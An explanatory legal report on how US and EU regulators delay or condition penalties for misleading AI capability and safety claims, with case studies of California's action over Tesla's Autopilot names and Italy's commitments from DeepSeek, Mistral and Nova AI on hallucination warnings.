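# Cure periods and deferred sanctions for AI developers' misleading capability and safety claims

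## Cure periods, deferred sanctions and misleading claims explained

Consumer protection law in the United States and the European Union forbids businesses, including those that sell artificial intelligence, to mislead their customers. An AI developer can break this rule with a capability claim, a public statement about what a system can do or how well it does it. It can also break it with a safety claim, a public statement about a system's risks or its developer's precautions. A regulator that finds such a claim misleading may seek a penalty immediately. Often it gives the company a chance to correct the claim first, and the penalty applies only if the company doesn't.

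Three legal devices can delay or prevent a penalty. A *cure period* is a fixed time in which a firm can avoid a penalty by correcting a violation. A *deferred sanction* is one that an authority has decided on, or could already impose by law, but postpones; it may lapse if the firm complies. A *conditional penalty* is one that an authority sets in advance and the firm owes only if a stated event happens, such as the breach of an order.

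A hypothetical company shows how they differ. It advertises a chatbot as "99% accurate", but the regulator tests the chatbot and finds that it answers 90% of questions correctly. Customers notice the errors, because they get one wrong answer in ten instead of the advertised one in a hundred.

### The same chatbot under each device

With a cure period, the delay comes before any lawsuit. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025) requires the state's attorney general to tell a company in writing which provisions it has allegedly broken, and bars the attorney general from suing for 60 days from that notice. If the chatbot company gets its letter on 1 March, it has until 29 April to fix the violation and send back a written statement, with documents that show how it did so and confirmation that it has changed its internal policies to prevent a repeat.

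The company is the first to decide whether it has corrected the claim, because the clause doesn't require the attorney general to approve the cure. An attorney general who disagrees can sue and let a court decide. If the company ignores the letter, the attorney general can sue once the 60 days are up, but still has to prove the violation. The example borrows only the Texas procedure, because the chapter that contains the clause governs particular uses of AI, such as systems built to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully, and has no rule against boastful advertisements.

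A deferred sanction comes much later in a dispute, after the regulator has heard the case, found "99% accurate" misleading and chosen a punishment, say a 30-day ban on selling the chatbot. The regulator then puts the ban off for 60 days. In California, *Government Code section 11519*, as reproduced by Public.law, allows an agency to include a stay (a formal suspension of an order) in its decision and to make the stay depend on terms of probation. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) combined a stay with a deadline in December 2025, when it gave Tesla 60 days to act on the word "autopilot" or face a 30-day suspension of its dealer licence, according to the department's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025).

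Here the 60 days run from the decision, and the agency that chose the ban also judges whether the new advertisement is good enough. The chatbot company is therefore in a weaker position than a company that has received a cure notice. If the chatbot company changes nothing, the ban takes effect after day 60, and the agency does not have to prove again that the advertisement was misleading.

A conditional penalty usually depends on an order about future conduct. Suppose the chatbot company signs a consent order, which is a binding order that a firm agrees to, usually without admitting wrongdoing. The company promises not to publish any accuracy figure that it cannot support, and each breach will cost it money. The duty begins when the order takes effect, with no grace period, and may last for decades. *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), which explains the US Federal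 Trade Commission (FTC) settlement with Workado, a seller of software for detecting AI-written text, gives a term of 20 years, with some exceptions. The regulator watches for breaches and has to establish one before the company pays. If the company keeps advertising 99%, it is in breach from the first day. If it switches to 90% and returns to 99% in the third year, it is in breach then, long after a cure period would have ended.

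Conditional penalties can also accumulate daily. In November 2026 the European Commission proposed giving itself new powers to enforce consumer law against large companies. The National Law Review's *The Commission's Consumer Package* lists among them periodic penalty payments of up to 5% of a company's average daily worldwide income. The Commission could also close a case without finding an infringement by accepting binding commitments, which are measures that a company offers and a regulator makes obligatory.

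### What makes a claim misleading

These devices apply only after somebody concludes that the claim breaks the law. The FTC (1983) set out the American test in a policy statement to Congress. The agency looks for a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. It must also be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. Because likelihood is enough, the FTC does not need to show that any customer believed the 99% figure and was harmed as a result.

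Under the reasonableness standard, sellers are not liable for unreasonable readings of their claims. The FTC quotes an old decision about Danish pastry, which a few misguided people may believe comes from Denmark. A baker who sells it under that name is not legally deceiving anyone. But if an advertisement has several reasonable meanings and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. The chatbot company may have used "accurate" to mean that its model matched the answer key on a set of school examination questions. If ordinary buyers understand it to mean that 99 of every 100 answers they get will be right, the company has to defend that meaning.

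Materiality is rarely hard to show in such a case. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and it also treats claims that significantly involve safety as material. Puffery, which is obvious exaggeration that no ordinary buyer takes seriously, generally escapes liability, so "the friendliest assistant on Earth" would probably be allowed. A percentage is much harder to excuse as puffery. The FTC once rejected that excuse even for the words "electronic miracle" in a television antenna advertisement.

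The main text in Europe is the European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), which member states implement through national laws. Its benchmark is the "average consumer", who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. A claim is misleading if it is false, or if its overall presentation is likely to deceive that person even though every fact in it is correct. It must also be likely to cause a decision, such as a purchase, that the person would not otherwise have made. The directive covers claims about a product's benefits, risks, expected results and test results, which include accuracy figures. Recital 18 says the average consumer test is "not a statistical test", so judges and authorities use their own judgment to decide how a typical buyer would react.

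A company can also mislead by leaving information out. The FTC treats an omission as misleading when buyers need the missing qualifying information to avoid a false conclusion, though a company need not disclose every fact that might be useful. Under the EU directive, a trader also omits material information by giving it unclearly or at the wrong time. If the chatbot scores 99% in English and 70% in Spanish, a company that advertises only the English score can still mislead customers who write in Spanish, even though the figure is true.

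An advertiser must also have evidence for a claim, called substantiation, when it makes the claim. The FTC (1984) requires a reasonable basis before an advertisement runs. The amount of evidence required depends on the type of claim and product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of gathering proof and the amount that experts in the field think reasonable. A company that writes "tests prove" must have at least the tests it refers to. So the chatbot company could break US law by publishing a figure it had no evidence for, even if the figure later turns out to be right. European courts and authorities can demand evidence for a factual claim during proceedings and treat the claim as inaccurate if the trader's evidence is missing or too weak.

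The EU directive protects consumers, so it does not cover claims that an AI developer makes only to business customers, or communication aimed at investors, such as annual reports. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November 2026, would replace the directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state and would carry over the rules on misleading actions and omissions. As the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains, the Commission itself could then impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, but the new rules would apply only 12 months after entry into force, and Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions.

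### Names, rates and safety statements

The same legal test applies to quite different sorts of statement, and the evidence that would settle a dispute differs with them.

Names such as Tesla's "autopilot" suggest an ability without giving a figure, and so do loose descriptive words. According to an article on Mondaq, a legal news site, a refrigerator maker advertised that its AI "automatically recognizes" what is in the fridge, so that owners "always know" what they have. The system recognised only 37 foods, and only when they were in the main compartment and either unpackaged or in clear containers. The dispute went before the National Advertising Division (NAD), the US advertising industry's self-regulator. Testing the camera alone could not decide the case, because the dispute was over what "always" leads a buyer to expect. The company agreed to drop the claims.

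Measured rates seem easier to check because a regulator can run its own test, but the result depends on the test material. Workado claimed that its detector could tell human from AI-generated text with over 98 percent accuracy. The FTC alleged that its accuracy on non-academic text from AI programs was around 53 percent, close to chance. The underlying model had been trained to classify academic writing, but Workado's customers were submitting marketing copy. A percentage means little unless the seller says what the test material was, and choosing a fair sample is itself a statistical problem.

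Statements about safety precautions are harder to check from outside. Some are about the product. The NAD also looked at a baby monitor whose maker promised that one feature would ensure children's safety. It found that the testing used small samples and lacked a documented method, and recommended that the company drop the assurance. Under the FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims*, claims about safety features need competent and reliable scientific evidence, a stricter standard than the reasonable basis required for ordinary claims. Other statements are about the developer's own conduct, for example "we test every model for dangerous abilities before release". Outsiders cannot learn whether anyone ran those tests by questioning the chatbot, because the proof is in the company's files.

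Consumer law covers only some statements of this last sort. Under the EU directive, a company misleads if it advertises that it follows a code of conduct and then breaks a firm, verifiable commitment in that code, provided the breach is likely to affect a consumer's decision. "We aim to be responsible" would not qualify as such a commitment. Both legal tests also depend on whether the claim affects the buyer's choice. A promise to keep a model from helping somebody build a weapon protects strangers more than it protects the subscriber, so a regulator might struggle to show that it led anyone to subscribe.

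### Changing the words or changing the product

The chatbot company can end the mismatch by changing the advertisement to say "90% accurate", or by keeping the 99% and saying which questions it applies to. This correction by words is quick and inexpensive, and a regulator can check it by reading the page. The new wording must pass the same test as the old, however, and a footnote often will not. The FTC says fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading headline. The NAD applied similar reasoning to Apple, which had advertised AI features as "available now" and added at the bottom of the page that some would arrive in later software updates. It rejected the footnote but accepted a prominent notice directly under each feature that was still to come.

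Correction by product means changing the product so that the existing advertisement becomes true. A company that overstated the load a ladder can bear could do this only through a recall. An AI developer that runs its chatbot on its own servers can replace the model version (the fixed model and settings served to users between two updates) for every customer overnight. If the new version scores 99%, the original claim is now accurate. But someone has to test the new version to know that, and the next update may lower the score again. The score can also rise for reasons customers would not welcome, since a chatbot that declines every difficult question will make fewer mistakes.

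Neither kind of correction does much for people who have already paid, and in US law neither erases the original violation. In the FTC's view, later proof of a claim does not absolve a firm that had no basis for it at the start, and a sale that begins with a deception may break the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. So a company that corrects its claim in time is forgiven, either by statute or at a regulator's discretion. Some remedies do address past claims. The Workado settlement requires the company to email eligible customers about the order, and EU member states may let their courts or authorities require a corrective statement.

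### Why regulators wait, and the objection to it

The clearest reason for cure periods is speed. A company can rewrite a web page in an afternoon, while a contested case may take years, during which the claim can stay up. Litigation also takes up the regulator's money and staff time. The FTC says a complaint is often inappropriate when later evidence proves a claim true, partly because of competing demands on its resources, but that it will not delay action while a firm creates that evidence.

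Waiting also makes allowance for honest mistakes. Under the EU directive, an authority can order a trader to stop without proving intention or negligence, so a company that chose its test questions badly is in the same position as one that made the number up. The law firm Crowell & Moring also observed in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standards for competent and reliable evidence of AI performance were still being developed. That is a fair argument for patience with a company whose testing method experts might dispute, but a poor one for a company whose own tests showed 90%.

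The objection to waiting is that the first violation goes unpunished. Suppose the chatbot company advertises 99% for a year, receives a notice on the Texas model, changes the figure to 90% a few days before the deadline and sends in its written statement. The attorney general can no longer sue over that violation, and the company keeps the year's subscriptions, including those it took from a rival that had honestly advertised 90%. A dishonest company can correct a web page as fast as a careless one, so the cure does not distinguish between them. How much this weakens deterrence depends on the chance of getting caught and the penalty for a relapse. Under the Texas act, a company that breaches its written statement owes between $10,000 and $12,000 for each violation, and between $2,000 and $40,000 a day for a violation that continues.

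## Tesla's driver-assistance names and California's stayed licence suspension

For about ten years, Tesla sold two driver-assistance products in California under names that suggested its cars could drive themselves. Autopilot, named in 2014, helped a car accelerate, brake and stay in its lane on a highway. Full Self-Driving (FSD), which followed in 2016, can also change lanes and obey traffic signals on city streets. Both are level 2 systems on the engineering association SAE's scale of driving automation, so the driver must pay attention throughout and remains responsible for the car.

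California's DMV licenses both car makers and car dealers. Tesla needs both licences because it builds cars in Fremont and sells them directly to the public. When the DMV decided that Tesla's driver-assistance names were misleading, it could threaten to suspend both licences.

### From the investigation to the hearing

The DMV began investigating Tesla's marketing in 2021. Electrek, a news site often sharply critical of Tesla, reported in *FSD false advertising case* that the agency found the company was describing its software differently to the public and to the DMV. On 28 July 2022 the agency filed two formal complaints, known as accusations (Los Angeles Times, 2022).

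The California DMV's *Accusation* (2022) against Tesla's dealer licence listed five dates between May 2021 and July 2022 on which the company had advertised with the two names, mainly on its website. The DMV also objected to a sentence promising trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat", and to a passage about a car that would read its owner's calendar, drive to the appointment and park itself. Tesla's website carried a disclaimer that drivers had to supervise the system, but the DMV argued that the disclaimer contradicted the names and so did not cure the violation. The agency sought suspension or revocation of the licence, and restitution to anyone who could prove a financial loss.

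The DMV's case against Tesla began in July 2022, nearly three years and five months before the agency decided it. The dealer accusation bears a July 2022 filing stamp, and a DMV secretary declared under penalty of perjury that she had served it on 28 July 2022. The press also dates the accusations to that month, but the DMV's own press releases date them to November 2023. The agency filed an amended version then, according to Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot*, which gives the title of the case as "First Amended Accusation".

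Tesla answered the amended accusation in December 2023. Its main defence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023), was that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had done nothing, so the company had relied on the agency's "implicit approval". Tesla also claimed that the First Amendment's free speech clause protected its advertising. The DMV also relied on a state law, passed in the meantime, that specifically forbids car makers from leading buyers to believe a vehicle is more autonomous than it is.

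Administrative law judge Juliet Cox heard the case from 21 to 25 July 2025. Such judges hear disputes between state agencies and licence holders, then propose a decision for the agency to review. According to Trellis' *California DMV Seeks Suspension of Tesla's Licenses Over Self-Driving Claims*, the DMV planned to call only two witnesses, the officer who had investigated the advertising and a legal expert on automation who sits on an SAE standards committee. Tesla's lawyer told the judge that the company had "clearly and consistently" explained that drivers must supervise both systems. Cox issued her proposed decision on 20 November 2025, and the DMV made it public when it adopted her findings on 16 December.

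### Why the judge found both names unlawful

Cox treated the two names differently, and found "Autopilot" ambiguous rather than plainly false. Tesla had long said that the word referred to an aircraft's autopilot, which does much of the work while a pilot stays in charge, and some buyers may well have understood it that way. But a reasonable person could also wrongly believe that a car on Autopilot doesn't need the driver's constant attention. In a passage quoted by Electrek, she placed the name in "a long but unlawful tradition" of companies using ambiguity to mislead customers while keeping some deniability about what they meant. The FTC likewise treats an advertisement with several reasonable meanings as deceptive if one of them is misleading.

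Cox called "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". Tesla had argued that no reasonable person would take the phrase to mean that the car fully drove itself, which amounts to calling the name puffery. Tesla also said that its sentence about trips with no action from the driver described what it intended for the future, but Cox pointed out that the sentence was in the present tense.

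The judge also considered surveys in which people who had seen Tesla's marketing said whether they thought the cars could drive themselves. Tesla had hired its own polling expert, and Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* (2026) reports that roughly a third of buyers in Tesla's poll were at least partly confused by the names. The figure is rough because Electrek doesn't give the questions or the sample size, and "at least partly" could cover mild uncertainty as well as real error. Still, Tesla commissioned the poll and had an interest in a low figure.

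The DMV did not need the surveys to win. Cox wrote that its power over vehicle advertising "does not depend on evidence" that an advertisement has actually deceived or harmed anyone. flyingpenguin's *Tesla Confesses to DMV That Autopilot is a Lie* (2026), a blog post openly hostile to Tesla, quotes these words from the decision.

Because the DMV did not have to prove harm, it had little reason to collect evidence of it, which left it with little to support a claim for compensation. Cox rejected restitution because the case had not established any quantifiable financial harm and because calculating each buyer's loss would be impractical. FSD had its own price, so a loss is conceivable, but calculating it would have required showing how much less each buyer would have paid under an honest name, and some buyers knew what they were getting.

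Cox therefore proposed suspending both licences for 30 days, which Tesla called "draconian". She wrote that Tesla had given "no reason for the DMV to expect" that it would change the Autopilot name, and she saw no reason to think the misrepresentations would stop without the possibility of suspension. Tesla had kept the name through more than three years of proceedings, which gave her prediction some support. She also noted that Tesla had already reworded its FSD marketing more than once, and concluded that another change would not be a great burden.

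### Sixty days or ninety

In the decision it set out on 16 December 2025, the California DMV kept the findings but softened the penalty. It immediately and permanently stayed the 30-day suspension of Tesla's manufacturer licence. It gave Tesla 60 days to act on its use of the term "autopilot" or face a 30-day suspension of its dealer licence.

The permanent stay removed the more serious threat, a shutdown of Tesla's Fremont factory. Transport Topics puts the plant's capacity at more than 650,000 cars a year, or roughly 54,000 a month, and closing it would have cut supplies well beyond California. The remaining threat, a 30-day ban on sales in the state, still mattered. Tesla registered about 135,000 new cars in California in the first nine months of 2025, about 11% of its worldwide deliveries in that period. At that pace, the ban would have affected the sale of some 15,000 cars, although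 many customers would presumably have waited a month.

Steve Gordon, the DMV's director, defended the softer penalty to reporters, saying he wanted to give Tesla "one more chance" and to be fair to a company that was "very important to the state" (Mui and Nieves, 2025, *California DMV gives Tesla more time after judge calls for suspending sales*). His explanation suggests that a small dealer with the same advertisements might not have received the same patience. Gordon could also cite a case in which the DMV had been severe. In 2023 it withdrew the licence of Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi business, after one of its vehicles dragged a pedestrian.

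Several news organisations reported that Tesla had 90 days to act, a figure that seems to come from Gordon's briefing. Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025), which carries a Reuters report, gives both a 90-day stay of the sales suspension and a deadline of 14 February 2026 for an appeal or a court challenge. That deadline is 60 days after the decision, whereas the 90 days would have ended on 16 March. Most likely, Tesla had 60 days to act, and the suspension could not begin until 30 days after that. The DMV has not publicly explained the difference, and both of its written announcements mention only the 60 days.

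### What the DMV accepted as a correction

Reuters reported that Tesla could satisfy the order by submitting a statement either that it had stopped using the name Autopilot for its driver-assistance software or that its cars could operate without a human actively monitoring them. The second option would have required changing the product rather than its name, and Tesla could not do that because the cars it sold to customers still needed supervision. The DMV no longer required anything of Tesla on "Full Self-Driving". Gordon explained that the agency had narrowed its focus to "Autopilot" because Tesla had changed the other name during the case, from "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

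Oddly, the threat of suspension applied only to "Autopilot", the name the judge had found ambiguous. Tesla kept selling "Full Self-Driving", a phrase she had found plainly false, with "(Supervised)" added to the name.

Tesla also changed its products, which the order did not require. In January 2026 it ended Autopilot as a standalone product in the United States and Canada. It also stopped including Autosteer, the lane-keeping feature, in new cars, as InsideEVs' *Now We Know Why Tesla Killed Autopilot* reports. At about the same time it stopped selling FSD for a single payment of $8,000 and offered it only by subscription, at $99 a month. Tesla had commercial reasons for some of these changes, since a buyer who wants a car that steers itself in its lane now has to pay every month. The DMV's deadline can explain when the Autopilot name disappeared, but not necessarily the other changes. In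 Europe, however, Tesla was still selling the older packages in February 2026, according to heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* (2026).

On 17 February 2026, the first working day after the deadline, the California DMV announced that Tesla had complied (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). The agency's grounds were that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California and had earlier modified "Full Self-Driving" to make clear that a driver must supervise. The DMV also said Tesla had avoided the suspension of both licences, although only the dealer licence had still been at risk.

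The DMV mentioned no test of the cars and no survey of buyers. Neither was needed for "Autopilot", because a name that no longer appears can't mislead new customers, and anyone can check a website for a word. The omission matters more for "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", because the DMV had argued in 2022 that a disclaimer which contradicts a misleading label does not cure it. A bracketed word inside the name is harder to miss than a sentence further down the page, and that may be enough. But only a survey of the kind the judge had already considered could show whether buyers now understand that they must watch the road the whole time. AP's *California regulators decide not to suspend Tesla sales in the state* summarised the outcome as regulators saying that Tesla had stopped misleading drivers about the safety of its cars, which is a stronger claim than a check of the wording can support.

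### If Tesla went back to the old names

The DMV did not say in either announcement what would happen if Tesla repeated the violation. It described no probation period, no monitoring and no fixed penalty for using "Autopilot" again. The stay on the manufacturer's licence is permanent. It is unclear whether the DMV could revive the dealer licence suspension it had already decided on or would have to file a new accusation and prove a new violation. Gordon said in December that Tesla could take simple steps to "permanently resolve this issue", which suggests that a new case would be needed. That case would be easier than the first, since the DMV could cite Cox's reasoning, but the first took more than three years. By contrast, the Texas law specifies penalty amounts for companies that breach a statement that they have cured a violation.

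Tesla has less use for the old name now that it has withdrawn the product that carried it, but it could quickly bring the feature back through a software update. Electrek doubted from the start that an order would have a lasting effect. It recalled that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had required lawyers to screen public statements by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, if they affected the share price, and judged that this had changed his behaviour very little. Electrek is not neutral about Musk, but the comparison is fair because the DMV's compliance check covered marketing, and much of Tesla's publicity comes from Musk's statements.

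### Tesla's suit against the finding

Tesla's lawsuit against the DMV is the clearest sign that the names might return. Tesla filed it in the Los Angeles County Superior Court on 13 February 2026, one day before the deadline, and asked the court to vacate the order, which it says "wrongfully and baselessly" labels the company a false advertiser (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). The company also wants to regain the right to use "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026).

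Tesla first argues that the DMV never proved that any California consumer was actually confused. Cox had already rejected the premise that such proof is needed, because she read the law as prohibiting misleading advertising even without a victim. To succeed, Tesla would have to persuade the court that she misread the law. Tesla's own poll also weakens its argument, if Electrek has reported the result correctly.

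Tesla's second argument, which is stronger on the facts, is that nobody could buy or use either feature without seeing "clear and repeated statements" that the car was not autonomous. Someone about to spend thousands of dollars on FSD probably did see a warning before paying. The DMV's answer, as in 2022, is that a seller may not advertise a false capability in large type and take it back in small type. The FTC takes a similar view of late disclosures, and a California court will have to decide how closely the state's rule matches it.

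Third, Tesla has again argued that the DMV knew about the names for years. The agency's silence doesn't show that the names were accurate, though it may explain why the company felt safe using them.

The stay let Tesla sue the DMV at little risk, because the company had changed its marketing and could keep its showrooms open while it contested the finding. If the court upholds the order, Tesla keeps the wording it has already adopted and owes nothing. If the court vacates it, the finding disappears and Tesla may use the old names again, subject to any other law. Electrek speculates that Tesla's real concern is the finding itself, which lawyers can cite in suits over crashes. Damages in those suits can be large. In August 2025 a Miami jury awarded $243 million after finding Autopilot partly responsible for a fatal crash, and a federal judge upheld the verdict in early 2026. The press had reported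 no ruling in the suit against the DMV by early December 2026, so it appears to be pending.

### The class action and the buyers who had already paid

Carrying out the suspension would not have paid past buyers anything, and Cox had refused restitution before the DMV softened the penalty. Once the DMV accepted the correction, its case ended without payment to people who had bought FSD under the old name. They could then seek compensation only through a private lawsuit.

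Thomas LoSavio and other California owners were already suing Tesla in federal court, alleging that it misled them into paying extra for software that does not work as promised. In August 2025, US District Judge Rita Lin allowed two groups of FSD buyers to sue as classes, meaning that a few plaintiffs could represent thousands in a single case. Their common claim concerned Tesla's website, which stated from October 2016 to August 2024 that its cars already had the hardware needed for full self-driving. In allowing the classes, Lin cited the question of whether the cars lacked the necessary sensors, as well as Tesla's inability to demonstrate a long-distance autonomous drive with any of its vehicles.

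Class actions over advertising usually require evidence that all the buyers were similarly exposed to the same statement. Lin accepted that a web page and a 2016 press conference by Musk might not be enough for an ordinary car maker. She made an exception because Tesla sells directly to customers and puts most of its product information on its own website or in Musk's public remarks, so buyers were more likely to have come across the claim.

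A three-judge panel of the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit disagreed on 16 October 2026 and vacated both classes because of how people bought the software. When a statement is on a package label, the panel wrote, "every purchaser necessarily has the allegedly misleading statement in front of him" (quoted in Vadum, 2026, *Tesla Wins Round In FSD False-Ad Suit As Court Tosses Class Certification*). Tesla's hardware statement was on its Autopilot page, and a customer could complete the purchase without opening it. The panel did not address whether the statement was true, and it returned the case to Lin.

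The DMV's finding could not have helped with this, although Electrek expected it to provide "fuel" for the class action when it came out. Cox had ruled on whether the advertising was misleading, and the Ninth Circuit's objection was about who had read it. The DMV case was also mostly about names, while the class action was about hardware claims. A case based on the name alone might more easily show exposure, since buyers could hardly miss the name Full Self-Driving, though Tesla would reply that they also saw its warnings.

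The owners have asked the full Ninth Circuit to clarify the standard for certifying such classes and to let their claims proceed (Chiem, *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*, 30 October 2026). Unless that court or Lin restores a class, each buyer has to sue alone. A few have won small claims cases against Tesla, according to Electrek. For most, a dispute over a purchase of several thousand dollars would hardly justify hiring a lawyer and an expert witness on automated driving.

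## Italy's binding commitments from DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI

Italy's competition authority (AGCM), which also enforces consumer law, closed three cases against chatbot companies in less than a year each, without making a finding in any of them. California's case against Tesla took more than three years and ended with a finding that the company had misled buyers. AGCM opened its three investigations in 2025, into DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, Mistral AI, a French one, and ScaleUp, a Turkish company whose Nova AI app gives access to chatbots built by others. It suspected all three of telling Italian users too little about hallucinations, which are inaccurate or invented outputs that a model presents as fact.

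AGCM's complaint was about missing information, and it did not accuse any of the three companies of publishing an inflated accuracy figure. DeepSeek offered its chatbot free and ran no advertising campaigns in Italy (AGCM, 2025). Its chat window carried one notice, "AI-generated, for reference only", which stayed in English even when people wrote in Italian. DeepSeek acknowledged in its terms of use that answers "may contain errors or omissions", but the terms were also in English, and users had to scroll to the bottom of the homepage to find the link. *Delibera n. 273/25/CONS* (2025), a resolution by Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM, quotes these allegations at length.

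The law requires that the omission could affect a commercial decision. Although DeepSeek's users paid nothing, AGCM reasoned that choosing DeepSeek over a competitor's chatbot is itself a commercial decision. It added that people who trust the chatbot's answers too much may make poor decisions about their health, money or legal affairs.

### Settling a case with promises

AGCM's 2024 rules of procedure, the *Regolamento sulle procedure istruttorie nelle materie di tutela del consumatore*, allow an official with good reason to suspect a violation to invite the company in writing to remove the problem, except in especially serious cases. If the company does so, AGCM can close the file without a formal investigation. This resembles a cure period, although the rules set no fixed time for the correction.

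Article 27(7) of the Italian Consumer Code lets a company under investigation by AGCM avoid a finding by submitting a form that describes what it will change. The company can improve its offer after talking to officials. DeepSeek filed its first offer on 15 September 2025 and had amended it twice by 21 November. If AGCM judges that the measures would remove the suspected unfairness, it makes them obligatory and closes the case without deciding whether the company broke the law. Practices that are manifestly unfair and serious do not qualify, so Mistral AI argued in its commitments form, the *Formulario per la presentazione degli impegni*, that its conduct was neither. The EU's AI Act has a similar procedure for developers of general-purpose models.

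AGCM has 240 days to finish a case against a company based abroad, and up to 60 more if the company offers commitments. DeepSeek's case took 258 days and Mistral's 259, counted from each opening notice.

Under its decision on DeepSeek, AGCM will fine the company between €10,000 and €10 million if it disobeys the decision. If DeepSeek disobeys repeatedly, AGCM may suspend its business for up to 30 days. AGCM can also reopen the case if DeepSeek does not carry out its commitments, if the facts behind the decision change, or if the company supplied incomplete, inaccurate or misleading information.

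The fine and the reopened case are separate risks. To impose the fine, AGCM would only have to show that DeepSeek had broken a promise. If it reopened the case, it would have to prove that the original lack of information was unfair, and could then punish that as well. *Italian transposition of the Omnibus Directive*, a memo by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, says the maximum fine for unfair practices is also €10 million, after a reform that doubled it.

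The fine for non-compliance is a conditional penalty, although AGCM set a range rather than a fixed amount. Unlike California's DMV in the Tesla case, AGCM had no deferred sanction to impose, because it had never found that DeepSeek did anything wrong.

DeepSeek had until 16 March 2026, 90 days after the decision of 16 December 2025, to put its measures in place. It also had to report to AGCM within 120 days of receiving the decision. In DeepSeek's case, the 120 days are the time limit for this report, although The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI* described them as a compliance window before potential fines. The commitments have no end date.

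### DeepSeek's new warnings

DeepSeek made four commitments, and the first three concern information. It promised a permanent banner in Italian directly below the box where users type, which reads, in translation, "AI-generated content. Always check the accuracy of the answers, which may contain inaccuracies." The text links to the terms of use, and a similar warning appears on the registration page, above the account creation button.

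The second commitment adds a warning inside answers on sensitive subjects, such as medicine, law and finance. DeepSeek already had one in English, "This response is AI generated, for reference only". The Italian replacement appears at the end of the answer and tells users that AI generated the response and to check its accuracy.

Under the third commitment, DeepSeek translates all of its terms of use into Italian, including the part about hallucinations. AGCM said this would be the first time the company had adapted its site for a particular country.

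AGCM considered the old banner's "for reference only" too generic. It thought the new text clearer because it tells people to check, uses the word "always" and mentions that answers may be inaccurate. It also counted the new banner's language, colour, font and link to the terms in its favour. The new text is an improvement because "always check" is an instruction, while a reader might take "for reference only" as a legal formality.

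The new text is still mild for the problem it describes. AGCM's definition of hallucinations includes invented information, but "inaccuracies" suggests a wrong date more than a court case that never happened. The warning inside medical and legal answers doesn't mention errors at all. It also depends on DeepSeek's software detecting that a question is sensitive. The company gave examples of sensitive subjects, but no definition and no figure for how many questions the software may miss. AGCM cited no survey of users and based its view that the banner works on its own reading of the text, much as the DMV relied on the word "(Supervised)" in Tesla's case.

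DeepSeek's *Formulario impegni* (2025), the commitments form annexed to the decision, matches the banner to the language of the question, but matches the terms of use to the country indicated by the user's IP address. So an Italian on holiday in Spain who asks a question in Italian should see an Italian banner that links to terms in another language.

### Mistral and Nova AI

AGCM (2026) accepted Mistral's commitments on 17 February 2026. The warning in its chatbot, Le Chat, reads, in translation, "Le Chat can make mistakes. Check the answers. Find out more." The mobile version is shorter because the screen is smaller. Mistral also translated its terms of service, expanded their passage on errors, and added links to them in the chat menu, on the sign-up and log-in pages and in the app stores.

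Mistral offered to install the improved web banner within a day of AGCM's acceptance and the app banner within a week. By the time AGCM decided, Mistral had completed everything except an Italian translation of its whole website, including the help pages on hallucinations. It had four months, until mid-June 2026, to finish the translation. Its report to AGCM was due at about the same time, 120 days after it received the decision. The fines and the grounds for reopening are the same as DeepSeek's.

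Unlike DeepSeek, Mistral shows the Italian warning based on the language of the browser or app. It decided against using the language of the question because that would require processing more data and the screen would keep changing for people who write in several languages. The drawback is that an Italian whose browser is set to English will see the warning in English.

ScaleUp's case included something closer to a capability claim. Nova AI lets people choose among models such as GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude. The free version offers only one of the smaller models, and the rest require a subscription. According to the allegations quoted in AGCOM's *Delibera n. 80/26/CONS* (2026), the company named different sets of models in different places and did not say which versions subscribers would get, so users could not judge what a subscription added to the free versions of the same chatbots. ScaleUp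 answered that its pop-ups had listed fewer models than it sold, so any confusion could only have driven customers away. This answer covers the model names but not the missing version information, which is what could lose a buyer money.

In its *Formulario per la presentazione degli impegni*, ScaleUp promised to show its plans, their features and their prices clearly before purchase, and to use a new homepage subtitle describing the app as "a single interface to multiple AI models". It also promised an Italian-language warning that answers may be inaccurate, in the web and mobile versions and on the registration page, and terms of service in Italian for users with an Italian IP address. The Next Web reports a 120-day period for all three companies. For ScaleUp, whose case AGCM closed in spring 2026, that period would have ended by about the end of August.

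Only DeepSeek committed to more than warnings. Neither Mistral nor ScaleUp appears to have promised to reduce errors, and ScaleUp could hardly have done so because it doesn't build the models.

### The promise to hallucinate less

DeepSeek's fourth commitment is to improve its models so that they produce fewer hallucinations. In the annex, the company began with workshops on Italian consumer law for its staff, after which it would write question-and-answer pairs to train its model against hallucinations. It then described technical measures for three stages of a model's life:

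- In pre-training, when a model learns from a huge body of text, DeepSeek filters out low-quality data.
- In post-training, when developers shape how the model answers, it uses the question-and-answer pairs and a reward model, a second model that scores answers and penalises hallucinated ones.
- In deployment, it lets the chatbot search the web and gives priority to authoritative sources.

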